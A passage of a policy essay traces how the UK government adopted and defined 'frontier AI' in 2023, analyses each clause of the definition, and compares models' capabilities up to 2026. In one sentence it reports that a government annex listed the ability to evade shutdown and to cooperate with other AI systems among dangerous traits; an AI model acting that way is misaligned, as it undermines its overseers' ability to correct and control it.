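None of these documents explains why officials preferred "frontier" to the alternatives. Neither does the history by Ritchie and colleagues, although one of its three writers, Markus Anderljung, was lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation*. Ritchie and colleagues write that the idea appealed to people who worked on AI policy because the most capable models needed ever more computing power, so a government could limit itself to a handful of the riskiest and leave most AI companies alone. They mention the renaming as a sign that the term had caught on, but do not claim that officials reasoned this way. Hogarth may have said more elsewhere, as may Matt Clifford, who advised ministers on the Taskforce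 and represented the Prime Minister in preparations for the summit.

### What can be inferred

The dates suggest that the summit was the most immediate cause. Officials had settled on "frontier AI" for the summit's objectives by 4 September and renamed the Taskforce on 7 September. At the same time, Clifford became vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, a move ministers said was meant to unite its work with the summit preparations. It would have been awkward for a Foundation Model Taskforce to prepare for a summit on frontier AI. The summit explains the timing of the name change, but not why its organisers had chosen the term.

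Officials may have taken the term from researchers or from companies. The government later acknowledged both, writing in its introduction to the summit that its definition built on "a number of existing definitions used by various civil society and corporate actors". The September definition shares wording with the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is good evidence that officials drew on researchers for it. The evidence about companies is more circumstantial. Sunak met the heads of three companies two or three weeks before the word appeared in the summit announcement, and four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in July. This shows contact and a common vocabulary, but not that any company asked the government to adopt the term.

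The change of term may also have been political. In its March white paper, the government had called specific measures on foundation models premature. By switching to "frontier AI", ministers could address the dangers of a few very powerful models without reopening that decision for everyone who built or adapted a foundation model. This explanation is plausible, but no document from these months directly supports it. Even if ministers wanted a narrower term so that they could regulate a narrower group, they were in no hurry to regulate. Ritchie and colleagues record Sunak saying shortly before the summit that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate".

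### An incomplete change

Hogarth was still using the old term on 7 September. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* (2023) quoted him as saying that the Taskforce was working to ensure "the safe and reliable development of foundation models".

Eleven days later, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published the first report of its review of "AI Foundation Models". The next day, in their statement to Parliament, ministers praised the review as an example of a regulator acting on its own initiative in line with the white paper. They did not suggest that "foundation models" was an outdated term.

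"Foundation model" is probably the better term for the CMA's purposes, because a competition regulator wants to know who supplies the models that other businesses depend on and whether those businesses could switch suppliers. Suppose three companies have models at the frontier and ten others sell slightly weaker ones. If customers are content with the weaker models, the market has thirteen suppliers. If the CMA reviewed only frontier AI, it would count three and might conclude that the market was far more concentrated than it was.

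In the same statement, ministers referred to concern about "the advanced capabilities of frontier AI and foundation models". Officials had described frontier AI earlier that month as a kind of highly capable foundation model, so by that description the second term already covered the first. It is unclear why ministers used both. They may have wanted to include weaker models, or they may just have put the new term next to the old one.

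They also said that the Taskforce would "deliver public sector use cases in Frontier AI models". This looks like the April plan to bring foundation models into public services, with the name of the technology changed. Taken literally, though, it commits the public sector to the most capable models, whether or not a service needs them. The new term suited the Taskforce's safety work much better than the public-service work it had inherited.

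The summit introduction clarified the terminology somewhat by giving the two terms separate glossary entries. It takes its definition of "foundation model" from Stanford and describes frontier AI models as "most often foundation models". The government had made "frontier AI" the heading for its safety work but could still use "foundation model" as a technical description.

On 2 November, exactly eight weeks after its renaming, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, as ministers announced in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The new name dropped "frontier", but ministers still described the organisation's task as evaluating the risks of "frontier AI models".

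### The other words officials could have used

"Large language model" was the most concrete of the alternatives. A UK Parliament transcript shows that a committee used it to frame an inquiry in which members also planned to discuss the Taskforce. The chair could begin by asking a witness what a large language model was and get an answer about a particular kind of machine learning.

The term "large language model" reveals little about capability. The Ada Lovelace Institute applied it to models with anywhere from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. The term also ties policy to text, but GPT-4 could already take images as input, and the Institute's explainer described Google's PaLM-E, which could direct a robot arm. A Large Language Model Taskforce might soon have had to argue about whether the systems that worried it were within its remit.

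"Generative AI" is a useful category for people concerned about copyright or faked photographs, but a poor one for a team worried about biological weapons. It includes a lot of harmless software, such as Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, and does not indicate whether a system has any knowledge of biology.

The case for "general-purpose AI" was largely diplomatic. Ritchie and colleagues recount that the European Parliament added references to "general-purpose AI systems" to its version of the EU's AI Act in June 2023. A shared term might have made British and European policy easier to compare. "General-purpose AI" is also easier for outsiders to understand than "foundation model". But European negotiators were still arguing about what the law should cover, so Britain would have been borrowing a term whose legal meaning might change.

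"General-purpose AI" does not separate strong models from weak ones either. The European definition that the Ada Lovelace Institute quoted covers any system that people can adapt to a wide range of uses it was not specifically designed for. EU negotiators kept this broad term, but later needed a narrower class for the most powerful general-purpose models, which might pose "systemic risk". They initially identified these by a compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. In September, British officials instead made "general-purpose" part of their definition of frontier AI.

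"Foundation model" had the advantage of already being in use, with a definition that researchers recognised. The term also emphasises a shared base, which suits the problem of a bank, a hospital and a school all building on the same faulty model.

A shared base matters much less for the dangers that Hogarth described. A criminal can ask a chatbot for help with a cyberattack whether or not anyone has built a product on the model behind it. So the case for a new term did not rest only on the number of models that "foundation model" covered. The old term also drew attention to a model's role as a foundation for other software, when the harm comes from what the model can do.

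"Frontier AI" was the only one of the five terms that compared models with one another. It picked out a group small enough for a new team to test, and the group's membership would change as better models appeared. "Frontier" was also easy to adopt because it was a convenient adjective, but its wide use made its meaning less clear. In his progress report, Hogarth wrote of frontier models, frontier systems, frontier risks, a "frontier AI researcher" and "the frontier of AI Safety". A "frontier risk" could mean any risk from a frontier model, including a familiar risk such as bias, or a risk that nobody had met before.

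The Taskforce was also interested in future models, so its interests never quite matched its name. Hogarth announced that it would work with ARC Evals, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, to assess risks "just beyond the frontier". Assessing these risks early was sensible, because a government that waits for a model to appear has little time to prepare for it.

Ministers could have narrowed their focus without adopting "frontier AI", a term that some people disliked. On 4 September officials had written that the summit would focus on risks from "the most powerful AI systems", which makes the same comparison without a metaphor. The Labour Party used similar words in its 2024 manifesto when it promised rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". But "the most powerful AI systems" is too long for the name of a taskforce, and "powerful" is no easier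 to measure than "frontier".

### Objections to "frontier"

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, raised the most practical objection two months before the renaming. Its explainer described "generative AI" and "large language model" as established terms but listed "frontier model" among the "more contested" ones, along with "artificial general intelligence". The institute found no consistent definition of the term and no agreed way to tell whether a model was at the frontier. Researchers often argued about how to test general performance, and some people used training compute as a rough substitute.

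The Taskforce could begin its work without an exact definition of "frontier AI". Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had already agreed to give it access to their models, and nobody seriously doubted that their newest ones were among the most capable. "Foundation model" is also imprecise, since nobody has fixed how broad the training data must be.

This is a good defence of the word as a name for a research team, but it would not help a company that needed to know whether a law applied to it. The government had not solved this problem when it adopted the term. In its September introduction to the summit, it promised further work to "specifically identify where the frontier of AI development currently is".

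A related complaint is that the frontier moves on while older models remain as dangerous as they were. Even *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, which recommended "frontier AI", warned that people who work on AI governance should not look only at the leading models. A supporter of the term can answer that testers should start with the newest models, which they know least about. That justifies testing those models first, but a government would still need another term for dangerous models that are no longer at the frontier.

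Other critics object to the metaphor. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) connects the word with American land grabs and gold rushes. It argues that the idea of territory free for the taking provided "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation", and warns that the same could happen with AI. On this view, "frontier" is a bad word for a safety policy because it encourages people to think that whoever arrives first may do as they like.

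British officials attached the word "frontier" to a programme of testing, which they justified by the risks to public safety. Nerlich observed that the definitions of 2023 had turned the word from an invitation to explore into something more like a danger sign. By that autumn some people found it too alarming. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, described the summit's subject as the future "x-risk" (existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) of "god-like" frontier AI, and contrasted this with the effects that AI was already having on people's jobs.

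The word "frontier" still kept its older, more flattering sense. Officials wrote in the summit glossary that frontier AI was at the cutting edge and therefore "offering the most opportunities but also presenting new risks". Nerlich, who thought the term was probably good at attracting attention, compared it to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. This ambiguity was useful to a government that wanted to warn about AI companies' products while attracting their investment. A survey could test whether the word makes the public more relaxed about AI or more frightened.

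The term "frontier AI lab" also flatters the companies, though it carries a warning too. On 4 September the government began talks about the summit with other countries and "some frontier AI organisations", so the label helped to define who would be consulted. The Taskforce also took advice from outside these companies. Hogarth's first partners included non-profit organisations and a cybersecurity consultancy, and he argued for neutral testers. The Taskforce's independence depended more on whom it hired and what it was free to publish than on what it called the models.

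Gina Helfrich went furthest in opposing the term. Her 2024 article in *AI and Ethics*, *The harms of terminology*, called for people to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'" altogether. Ritchie and colleagues cite it for the concern that regulating frontier AI would focus effort on speculative risks to national security. If that is right, the term does harm even when everyone agrees on its definition, because it directs money and expertise towards dangers that may never arrive. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* argues more generally that how a technology is framed can strongly influence both policy agendas and how well laws work.

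The best reply to Helfrich's objection is that the British government changed its priorities before it changed its terminology. It made safety research a key focus of the Taskforce in June, while it was still the Foundation Model Taskforce, and the team could have studied cyberattacks and biological weapons under that name indefinitely. Hogarth could also answer the charge of speculation by pointing out that tests are how one finds out whether a danger is real. These replies do not fully answer the objection, because "foundation model" does not imply danger and so leaves officials free to move on to other issues the term covers, such as bias or competition. In the September press release, the government explained the Taskforce's new name by citing threats to public safety and global security, which would have made it harder for the team to spend its time on anything else.

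## The official definition, clause by clause

The government gave two definitions of frontier AI in September 2023. The first, published on 7 September, was based on how dangerous a model might be. The second, published on 25 September, was based on how a model compares with the best of its day, and officials kept to it in the papers they published in October for the summit.

### From danger to rank

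On the day the Taskforce changed its name, the technology news site UKTN, in *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands*, quoted a definition of the models the Taskforce would advise on: "highly capable foundation models" with possible dangerous capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". UKTN did not name the document it was quoting, but the definition matches, word for word, the one in the summary that Anderljung and colleagues had put on GovAI's website in July. The abstract of the full paper mentions "severe risks to public safety" but not global security, so whoever drafted the British wording probably drew on the summary. The summary also listed, among its open questions, how the proposed rules would fit with Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce.

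Other official wording from that month was milder. When the University of Birmingham announced that one of its academics had joined the Taskforce, it reproduced a government text in which frontier models pose "potential safety risks if not developed responsibly". On 19 September, ministers told Parliament about systems that could pose "significant risks". They were still explaining "frontier AI" in terms of danger less than a week before officials published a definition that does not mention danger.

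In its introduction to the summit, the UK government defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do "a wide variety of tasks". The models must also "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

| | Danger-based definition (7 September) | Relative definition (25 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Highly capable foundation model | Highly capable general-purpose model |
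| Deciding condition | It could severely threaten public safety and global security | It equals or beats the most advanced models of the day |
| What a tester must find out | What harm the model could do | How the model compares with its rivals |
| How a model leaves the class | Evidence shows that it is not dangerous enough | Better models overtake it |
| Can the class be empty? | Yes | Only if even the best models are not "highly capable" |

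The difference in the last row affected whether the taskforce had anything to test. In July, Anderljung and colleagues thought that no foundation model then in use was dangerous enough to count as frontier AI. If they were right, their definition would have left the taskforce with no frontier AI to test on the day it took the name, whereas the relative definition gave it several models immediately.

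A model can meet either definition without meeting the other, and which one it meets can change over time. Suppose a company releases a foundation model in January that matches its best rivals, and thorough tests give no reason to think it could do severe harm. It meets only the relative definition. By December several better models are on sale, and users have connected the January model to new software tools that enable it to guide a novice through making a pathogen. It now meets only the danger-based definition. This could happen because a model can improve after its release. The UK government listed better prompts, better tools and extra fine-tuning among the cheap ways to improve a finished model in its October discussion paper.

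Officials moved the reference to danger from the definition of frontier AI to the scope of the summit. In the introduction they wrote that the most dangerous capabilities were likely to be at the frontier of general-purpose AI and, in some cases, in narrow systems. The wording of 7 September made "frontier AI could be dangerous" true by definition, but under the later wording it is a claim that tests might confirm or refute.

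Neither the introduction nor the October papers explain the switch or mention the earlier definition. The introduction credits definitions from civil society and companies. One likely source is the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, whose July definition required a frontier model to "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The British clause is almost the same but adds "match or", which brings in the best models already in use.

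The similarity suggests that officials adapted the companies' wording. It is better evidence of industry influence than the meetings and the timing of events that summer, though it does not show that any company asked for the change. A company would presumably prefer its product to be called one of the most advanced in the world than a possible threat to global security. But researchers had also found serious faults in defining the term by danger, and officials may simply have agreed with them.

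### "Highly capable"

The discussion paper's glossary defines capabilities as the range of tasks an AI system can perform "and the proficiency with which it can perform them". So a highly capable model performs many tasks, performs tasks well, or both. The definition sets no minimum for range or proficiency.

The phrase "highly capable" may be redundant, because the definition already requires a model to equal the most advanced models in the world. It would matter only as a minimum standard, in a world where even the best models were poor. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which the Government Office for Science prepared to accompany the discussion paper, describes something like that world. In one of its five scenarios for 2030, the systems at the frontier are only "moderately capable". If "highly capable" is a minimum standard, that scenario has no frontier AI. The office still placed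 those systems at the frontier, so it seems to have thought that being among the most advanced was enough.

### "General-purpose" and "a wide variety of tasks"

These two phrases may state the same requirement. But "purpose" could refer to what the developer intended, while performing tasks depends on what the model can do. Suppose a company builds a model only to write computer code, then finds that it also drafts contracts, translates Spanish and answers questions on chemistry. The model can perform a wide variety of tasks, but the company did not build it as a general-purpose model.

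Officials did not settle whether "general-purpose" refers to what a model is designed to do or what it can do. Their definitions of narrow AI, the opposite of general-purpose AI, differ on this point. The summit introduction defines it as AI "designed to perform a specific task", which would make the coding model narrow. The discussion paper defines it as a system that "performs well on a single task or narrow set of tasks", which would not. Ability is the better test for a safety policy, because a dangerous chemistry answer is just as dangerous when the developer didn't expect it.

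The definition doesn't specify how many tasks make up "a wide variety", and a number would not help much without a way to count tasks. Translating from English into French and from English into German could be one task or two. The discussion paper lists twelve things that frontier AI can do, with varying reliability. "Translate between multiple languages" is a single item, and so is explaining why a joke is funny.

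The best reason for requiring breadth is that it makes a model hard to check. In the discussion paper, officials pointed out that nobody can exhaustively evaluate every use of a system that works in an open-ended setting such as conversation. A tester can at least try to cover everything that a chess program does. Breadth is a weaker guide to how dangerous a model is. In Annex A, the UK government stated that a model's risks come from its capabilities and how people use it, not from the breadth of tasks at which it can match a human. That remark was about artificial general intelligence, but it applies equally to frontier AI. A model that can do only three things may be more worrying than one that can do three hundred harmless things, if one of the three is designing a virus.

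Even the Government Office for Science did not always require frontier AI to be general-purpose. In another of its scenarios for 2030, "relatively narrow but capable AI systems" are at the frontier. Here "frontier" has its everyday meaning of the most advanced work of any kind.

"General-purpose" also replaced "foundation" in the wording of 7 September, and this change has a clearer rationale, since it means the definition is no longer tied to one way of building AI. In the discussion paper, officials noted that frontier AI might in future be built on something other than language models, and in Annex A they suggested that developers might combine several narrower models into a more general system. Such a system might not count as a "foundation model", however dangerous it was. "General-purpose" fits it better, though someone would still have to decide whether several combined models count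 as a model.

### "Match or exceed"

This clause separates frontier AI from other general-purpose AI, and it is the least precise. A model has to match the capabilities of the most advanced models, but the definition does not specify whether it must match all, most or only some of those capabilities.

The question matters because leading models are good at different things. According to Annex A, in 2023 GPT-4 could accept a prompt of about 24,000 words and Anthropic's Claude about 75,000. A model's ability can also vary within one subject. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 11 per cent on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test, but in the bottom 20 per cent on a harder school mathematics competition.

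Suppose everyone agrees on two tests, one in programming and one in biology, and models A and B are the most advanced in the world. A scores 90 in programming and 70 in biology, while B scores 75 in programming and 85 in biology. Then two new models appear: C, which scores 80 in both, and D, which scores 76 in programming and 20 in biology.

| What "match" might mean | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
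| Equal the best score on every test | No | No | No | No |
| Equal one leading model on every test | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Equal a leading model's average score | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal a leading model on at least one test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The strictest reading cannot be right, because it excludes every model, even those that define the frontier. The loosest includes D, which knows almost no biology. The other two are both sensible, but they differ on C, an all-rounder that may be as useful to a criminal as either leader. Averaging also requires somebody to decide how much weight each test gets, a difficulty that Shevlane and colleagues had acknowledged in May.

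The word "match" also needs a margin. Two models that each get 85 per cent of questions right in the long run will often score three or more points apart on a 200-question test by chance. A rule that required equal scores would sometimes separate equally good models.

The definition refers to models, but people often use a model as part of a larger system, so it is unclear which of the two testers should compare. The discussion paper describes "scaffolds", which are programs that prompt a model to make a plan, carry it out step by step and use tools such as a web browser. A weaker model with a good scaffold may outperform a stronger one without one. Testers who compare models alone may therefore miss abilities that users will have within weeks. But if they compare complete systems, a model could reach the frontier because someone else wrote a better scaffold for it.

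Test scores can mislead for more ordinary reasons. Officials warned in Annex A that a model may have seen the questions during training, which inflates its score, and that the wording of a prompt can raise or lower performance. Developers tend to run the most extensive evaluations themselves, with little peer review.

Finally, the definition does not identify the models to match. "Most advanced models" could mean the top two or the top twenty. It is also unclear whether unreleased models count. Annex A notes that people outside the companies find it hard to monitor models they cannot use. If unreleased models set the standard, outsiders cannot tell where the frontier is, and a company with the best released model might be behind without knowing it.

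### "Today's"

"Today" could mean the autumn of 2023, when officials wrote the definition, or the day somebody reads it. Under the first reading, the standard is fixed, and more and more models meet it as the technology improves. Under the second, the standard rises with the best models, and older ones no longer meet it.

The gap between these readings widens quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing since November 2023, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a model that equalled the best at the start and never changed would, two years later, perform at an eighth of the level of the best models on the relevant measure. It would still be frontier AI if "today" meant the start of that period, but clearly not if "today" meant the current date.

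Officials mostly wrote as though the frontier moved, which is also the natural reading of the word. In the summit introduction they promised to work out where the frontier was and "where it may advance to in the future". In Annex A they described frontier AI in an imagined 2030 as "the most capable and general models available in 2030", and expected open-source models to improve but stay behind the frontier. But nobody wrote this movement into the definition, and the discussion paper's wording has dated awkwardly. Its web version, last updated in April 2025, still lists the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as those that count "today".

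One passage in Annex A fits neither reading. It states that future systems will need enhanced capabilities, relative to those of 2023, to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". These include better memory, planning and accuracy, more autonomy, and some ability to improve themselves after release. Yet the most advanced models of 2023 already met the definition, since they necessarily matched their own capabilities. The Government Office for Science most likely saw generality as a goal that developers had only partly reached. A few paragraphs later it noted that most definitions of artificial general intelligence would require the same abilities. Here, therefore, "frontier AI" meant something close to human-level AI, a much higher standard than officials had set.

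### Variants and official status

The main wording is identical in the introduction, the discussion paper and Annex A, but the glossaries differ. The introduction's glossary adds that frontier models are "most often foundation models" and that frontier AI "can then enable narrow use cases". The first addition describes the class without limiting it, and the second is a reminder that a company can build a single-purpose product on a general model. The first page of the introduction also has a looser definition, "the most recent advances in AI". The most recent models are not always the most capable, since companies regularly release small, cheap ones.

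The discussion paper's glossary omits both "highly capable" and "general-purpose". It defines frontier AI as any AI model that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed today's best models. On most readings this covers the same models, which supports the suspicion that the missing words added little. Annex A's glossary restores them. These differences look like small inconsistencies between documents written in a hurry by different people, rather than disagreements over policy.

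The documents also differ in their stated authority. The government's website classes the UK government's introduction as "guidance". The introduction uses the government's own voice ("We understand frontier AI to be"), but this understanding was provisional because officials planned to discuss it with summit attendees. The discussion paper adopts the definition "for the purposes of the Summit" and carries a notice that it does not represent a government policy position. Annex A has a similar notice, "Not a statement of government policy", but calls the wording "the government's chosen definition".

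These statements are compatible, because a paper can accurately report the government's chosen definition without its other contents being policy. But they leave unclear how widely the definition applies. The discussion paper gives it as a working definition for a two-day event, while Annex A presents it as the government's definition without that limit. None of the three documents placed a legal duty on anybody, so in the autumn of 2023 no company gained or lost by having a model that met the definition.

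### For and against a relative definition

Officials never need to update the relative definition, as long as "today" in "today's most advanced models" refers to when the definition is read rather than when it was written. A list of named models goes out of date with the next release, and a compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve.

The relative definition also does not require anyone to establish danger first, so it avoids the circularity that Anderljung and colleagues had noticed in their own definition. This mattered to the Taskforce because its job was to find out whether the leading models were dangerous, and under the wording of 7 September it would have needed a provisional answer to know which models fell within its remit. Under the relative definition, testers can choose a model because it is among the best, and it still counts as frontier AI if they find it safe.

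Ranking models is also easier than judging them in absolute terms. A tester can see that one model solves more biology problems than another without knowing how many a model would have to solve before it could help a terrorist.

The main objection to defining frontier AI by rank is that the threshold moves as models improve. Suppose five models can help someone make a weapon, and all five are at the frontier. A year later, ten better models that are just as dangerous have overtaken them. Only those ten now count as frontier AI, although the original five are no safer than before.

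A moving threshold also creates uncertainty for developers. A company that begins a year's work on a model in January cannot know what its rivals will have released by December, so it cannot tell whether its own model will be at the frontier. This uncertainty would matter a great deal if the company had to take precautions during training, although it did not matter for deciding what to discuss at a summit.

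The other objection is that there was no agreed test. Officials wrote in Annex A that "universally agreed metrics" did not yet exist, but they meant metrics for particularly dangerous or helpful characteristics. The dangerous ones included the ability to evade being shut down and to cooperate with other highly capable AI systems. The lack of such metrics counts most heavily against the danger-based definition, which nobody can apply without some measure of danger.

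The relative definition instead needs a measure of general capability, and the situation there was only somewhat better. Annex A lists several obstacles to monitoring AI, including disagreement among experts about how to measure progress and a shortage of evaluation tools. It also notes that companies need investors to think their models are powerful. Without agreed tests, a company could advertise results that put its model at the frontier and, if the label ever carried legal duties, show a regulator results that did not.

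## Which systems count as frontier AI: worked cases

To apply the October 2023 definition to a model, an official had to decide whether the model could do a wide variety of tasks and whether it matched or exceeded the most advanced models of the day. The discussion paper gave examples of systems that met the definition and systems that did not, but several well-known systems of the time did not fit clearly into either group.

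### Cases from late 2023

The UK government counted the large language models behind the chatbots ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Bard (Google) as frontier AI. It excluded DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, the protein model AlphaFold and OpenAI's text-to-image model DALL·E 3. Officials did not rule on the last four systems in the table, so those verdicts are inferences from the wording.

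| System | Frontier AI in late 2023? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, behind the paid version of ChatGPT | Yes | It had many abilities, and no released model was better overall |
| The models behind Claude and Bard | Yes | Officials named them, though GPT-4 was stronger |
| AlphaGo | No | It plays one game |
| AlphaFold | No | It predicts the structures of proteins |
| DALL·E 3 | No | It can draw almost anything, but it only makes pictures |
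| GPT-3.5, behind the free version of ChatGPT | Probably not | It was broad enough but clearly weaker than GPT-4 |
| Llama 2 | Probably not | It was broad enough but closer to GPT-3.5 than to GPT-4 |
| GPT-4 with extra training in biology | Yes, if it keeps its other abilities | It would still match the best general models |
| Llama 2 with extra training in biology | Probably not, even if it beats GPT-4 at biology | It would match the leaders in only one subject |

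The inclusion of Claude and Bard suggests that officials did not use "match" to mean equalling the best model overall. By that standard, GPT-4 would have been the only frontier AI in October 2023, judging by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. Officials could not have consulted the index, because Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built it later. They may have allowed a margin below the leader, or thought that matching GPT-4 at some tasks was enough. Or they may have just listed the three best-known chatbots.

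Officials excluded DALL·E 3 and the other narrow systems because these systems "cannot perform as wide a variety of tasks". This treats making pictures as one task, which is reasonable, since DALL·E 3 cannot answer questions or write programs. But from October 2023, paying ChatGPT users could get pictures from DALL·E 3 by asking the chatbot, so a single conversation could involve both a frontier model and a narrow one.

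GPT-3.5 is hard to classify because officials named products instead of models. "Those underlying ChatGPT" seems to include GPT-3.5, which most ChatGPT users were using. Yet in the same paper officials described the advance from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as substantial. On calculus questions, GPT-3.5 did worse than most people, while GPT-4 did about as well as the median person. GPT-3.5 was too far behind to "match" GPT-4 in any ordinary sense of the word, so officials probably had GPT-4 in mind.

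Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run or modify it. In Meta's own comparison, the largest version scored close to GPT-3.5 and well below GPT-4 on a test of general knowledge. An official who counted GPT-3.5 as frontier AI because it powered ChatGPT would therefore have had trouble excluding Llama 2.

The biology cases arise because fine-tuning is a cheap way to improve a model in one field. GPT-4 fine-tuned on biology would still be frontier AI if it kept its other skills. If the training ruined those skills, the model would start to look like narrow AI, but the definition doesn't set the point at which it would become narrow.

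A fine-tuned Llama 2 is the more troubling case, because it could equal GPT-4 at the one capability a regulator cares about and still not count as frontier AI. AISI found something similar when it tested how much conversations with language models changed people's political attitudes. Small open-source models trained specifically to persuade could rival larger, more expensive ones. Such a model would count as frontier AI only under the loosest reading of "match", which accepts equality on a single test.

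### GPT-4 in late 2026

GPT-4 was the clearest example of frontier AI in 2023. If "today's most advanced models" means those of the current date, GPT-4 is not close to qualifying three years later. Epoch AI gives it a score of 125.8 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and gives GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, 167 on its September 2026 page about that model.

| Date | Leading model | Leader's score | GPT-4's distance behind |
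|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | about 142 | about 16 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | about 24 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | about 41 |

Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and it warns that a score means nothing alone. Scores are meaningful only in comparison, and a ten-point gap is meant to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. If that relationship still held, 41 points would be about eight doublings, or a factor of more than 250. It may well not hold over so large a gap, but GPT-4 would be far behind on any plausible conversion.

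It is less clear when GPT-4 stopped being frontier AI. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, overtook it in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. On the strictest reading, GPT-4 stopped qualifying that month. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released later that year, was only about four points ahead of GPT-4, and an official who had counted Claude and Bard as frontier AI in 2023 might still have counted GPT-4 then. By December, o1 was about 16 points ahead, and the case for still including GPT-4 was weak.

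A class that contained only the top model would be hopelessly unstable. The Decoder counted 17 changes of leader after Claude 3 Opus took first place, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. A company could spend longer than that filling in the paperwork. So the class needs a margin, and the choice of margin decides who is in it. Against a leader on 167 points, the scores in Epoch AI's table give these results:

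- A margin of five points excludes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (161.0), which appeared in April and June 2026.
- A margin of ten points includes both of those models but excludes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (155.1) and Meta's Muse Spark (154.6).
- A margin of fifteen points includes all four, and also GLM-5.2 (152.7), an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

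The 2023 definition gives no reason to prefer any of these margins. The scores are also too imprecise to be relied on much near a boundary. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Claude Fable 5, for example, is about 158 to 169. Epoch AI also recalculates every score together when it adds new results, so a model near the cut-off could enter or leave the class without being retested.

If "today's" means the autumn of 2023, the class includes GPT-4 but also almost everything else. GPT-5 nano, the smallest and cheapest version of OpenAI's 2025 flagship, scores about 141, fifteen points more than GPT-4. The definition would therefore no longer single out the most advanced AI.

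An official would have to state which version of GPT-4 a ruling covered, whichever reading they chose, because "GPT-4" does not identify one model. OpenAI later used it in the names of GPT-4o, whose November 2024 version scores 129, and GPT-4.1, which scores 138.

### How quickly other developers catch up

Overtaken models matter partly because there are so many of them. Ian Hogarth gave some early figures to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September 2023, five days after his Taskforce took its new name. In the transcript, *Large language models* (2023), he recalled that GPT-3 was the only model of its scale in the world when OpenAI trained it, "and now there must be 100-plus". GPT-3 dates from 2020, so this increase took about three years. He said GPT-4 had also been the only model of its scale when OpenAI trained it, and expected there would "probably" be ten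 such models by the middle of 2024.

Hogarth gave these estimates from memory, to make the point that computing power was getting cheaper, so more people could afford to train a model of a given size. Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI described another way for small firms to get a model. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that GPT-4 had cost something like $100 million, but that some developers had published their expensive models, which a small firm could adapt without paying for the original training.

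Epoch AI's table allows a later count based on test performance instead of scale. By mid-2026, at least nine companies, five American and four Chinese, had models that scored 140 or more, well above GPT-4. GPT-5, then the best model in the world, scored 150 in August 2025. Google had passed that score by November 2025 and Anthropic by February 2026. Meta, Z.ai and Moonshot followed in April and Alibaba in May. At least six other companies had matched GPT-5 in under ten months, and DeepSeek and xAI had come within about a point.

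By that time the leaders had advanced further, so most of these companies had reached GPT-5's level without reaching the frontier. The relative definition keeps the class small however many developers reach a given level. But the question Hogarth had raised with the Lords was how safe the spread of these capabilities would be. Answering it would require counting all the models above a fixed level, including those that no longer rank near the top.

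### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case for a definition of frontier AI that covers only the leading systems. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot monitor or ban users, and anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI put open-source models four to eight months behind the best closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. It drew on two outside sources, in which the gap was four months on a collection of mainstream tests and at most eight on the task-length measure from METR (formerly ARC Evals). AISI suggested that the gap might be smaller on the mainstream tests because developers trailing the leaders tune their models for them, or because open models struggle more with long tasks. Epoch AI likewise warns that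 its index may understate the gap, since some evidence suggests that open-weight developers optimise harder for benchmarks.

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own measurements of cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole computer networks, including one with 32 steps that it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the simulated attack. AISI concluded that open-weight models lagged closed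 ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025.

This lag is the time an open model takes to equal an older closed one, so it does not measure how much better the newest closed models are. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat them. That July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that a new model from Moonshot performed "significantly below" the most recent leading models.

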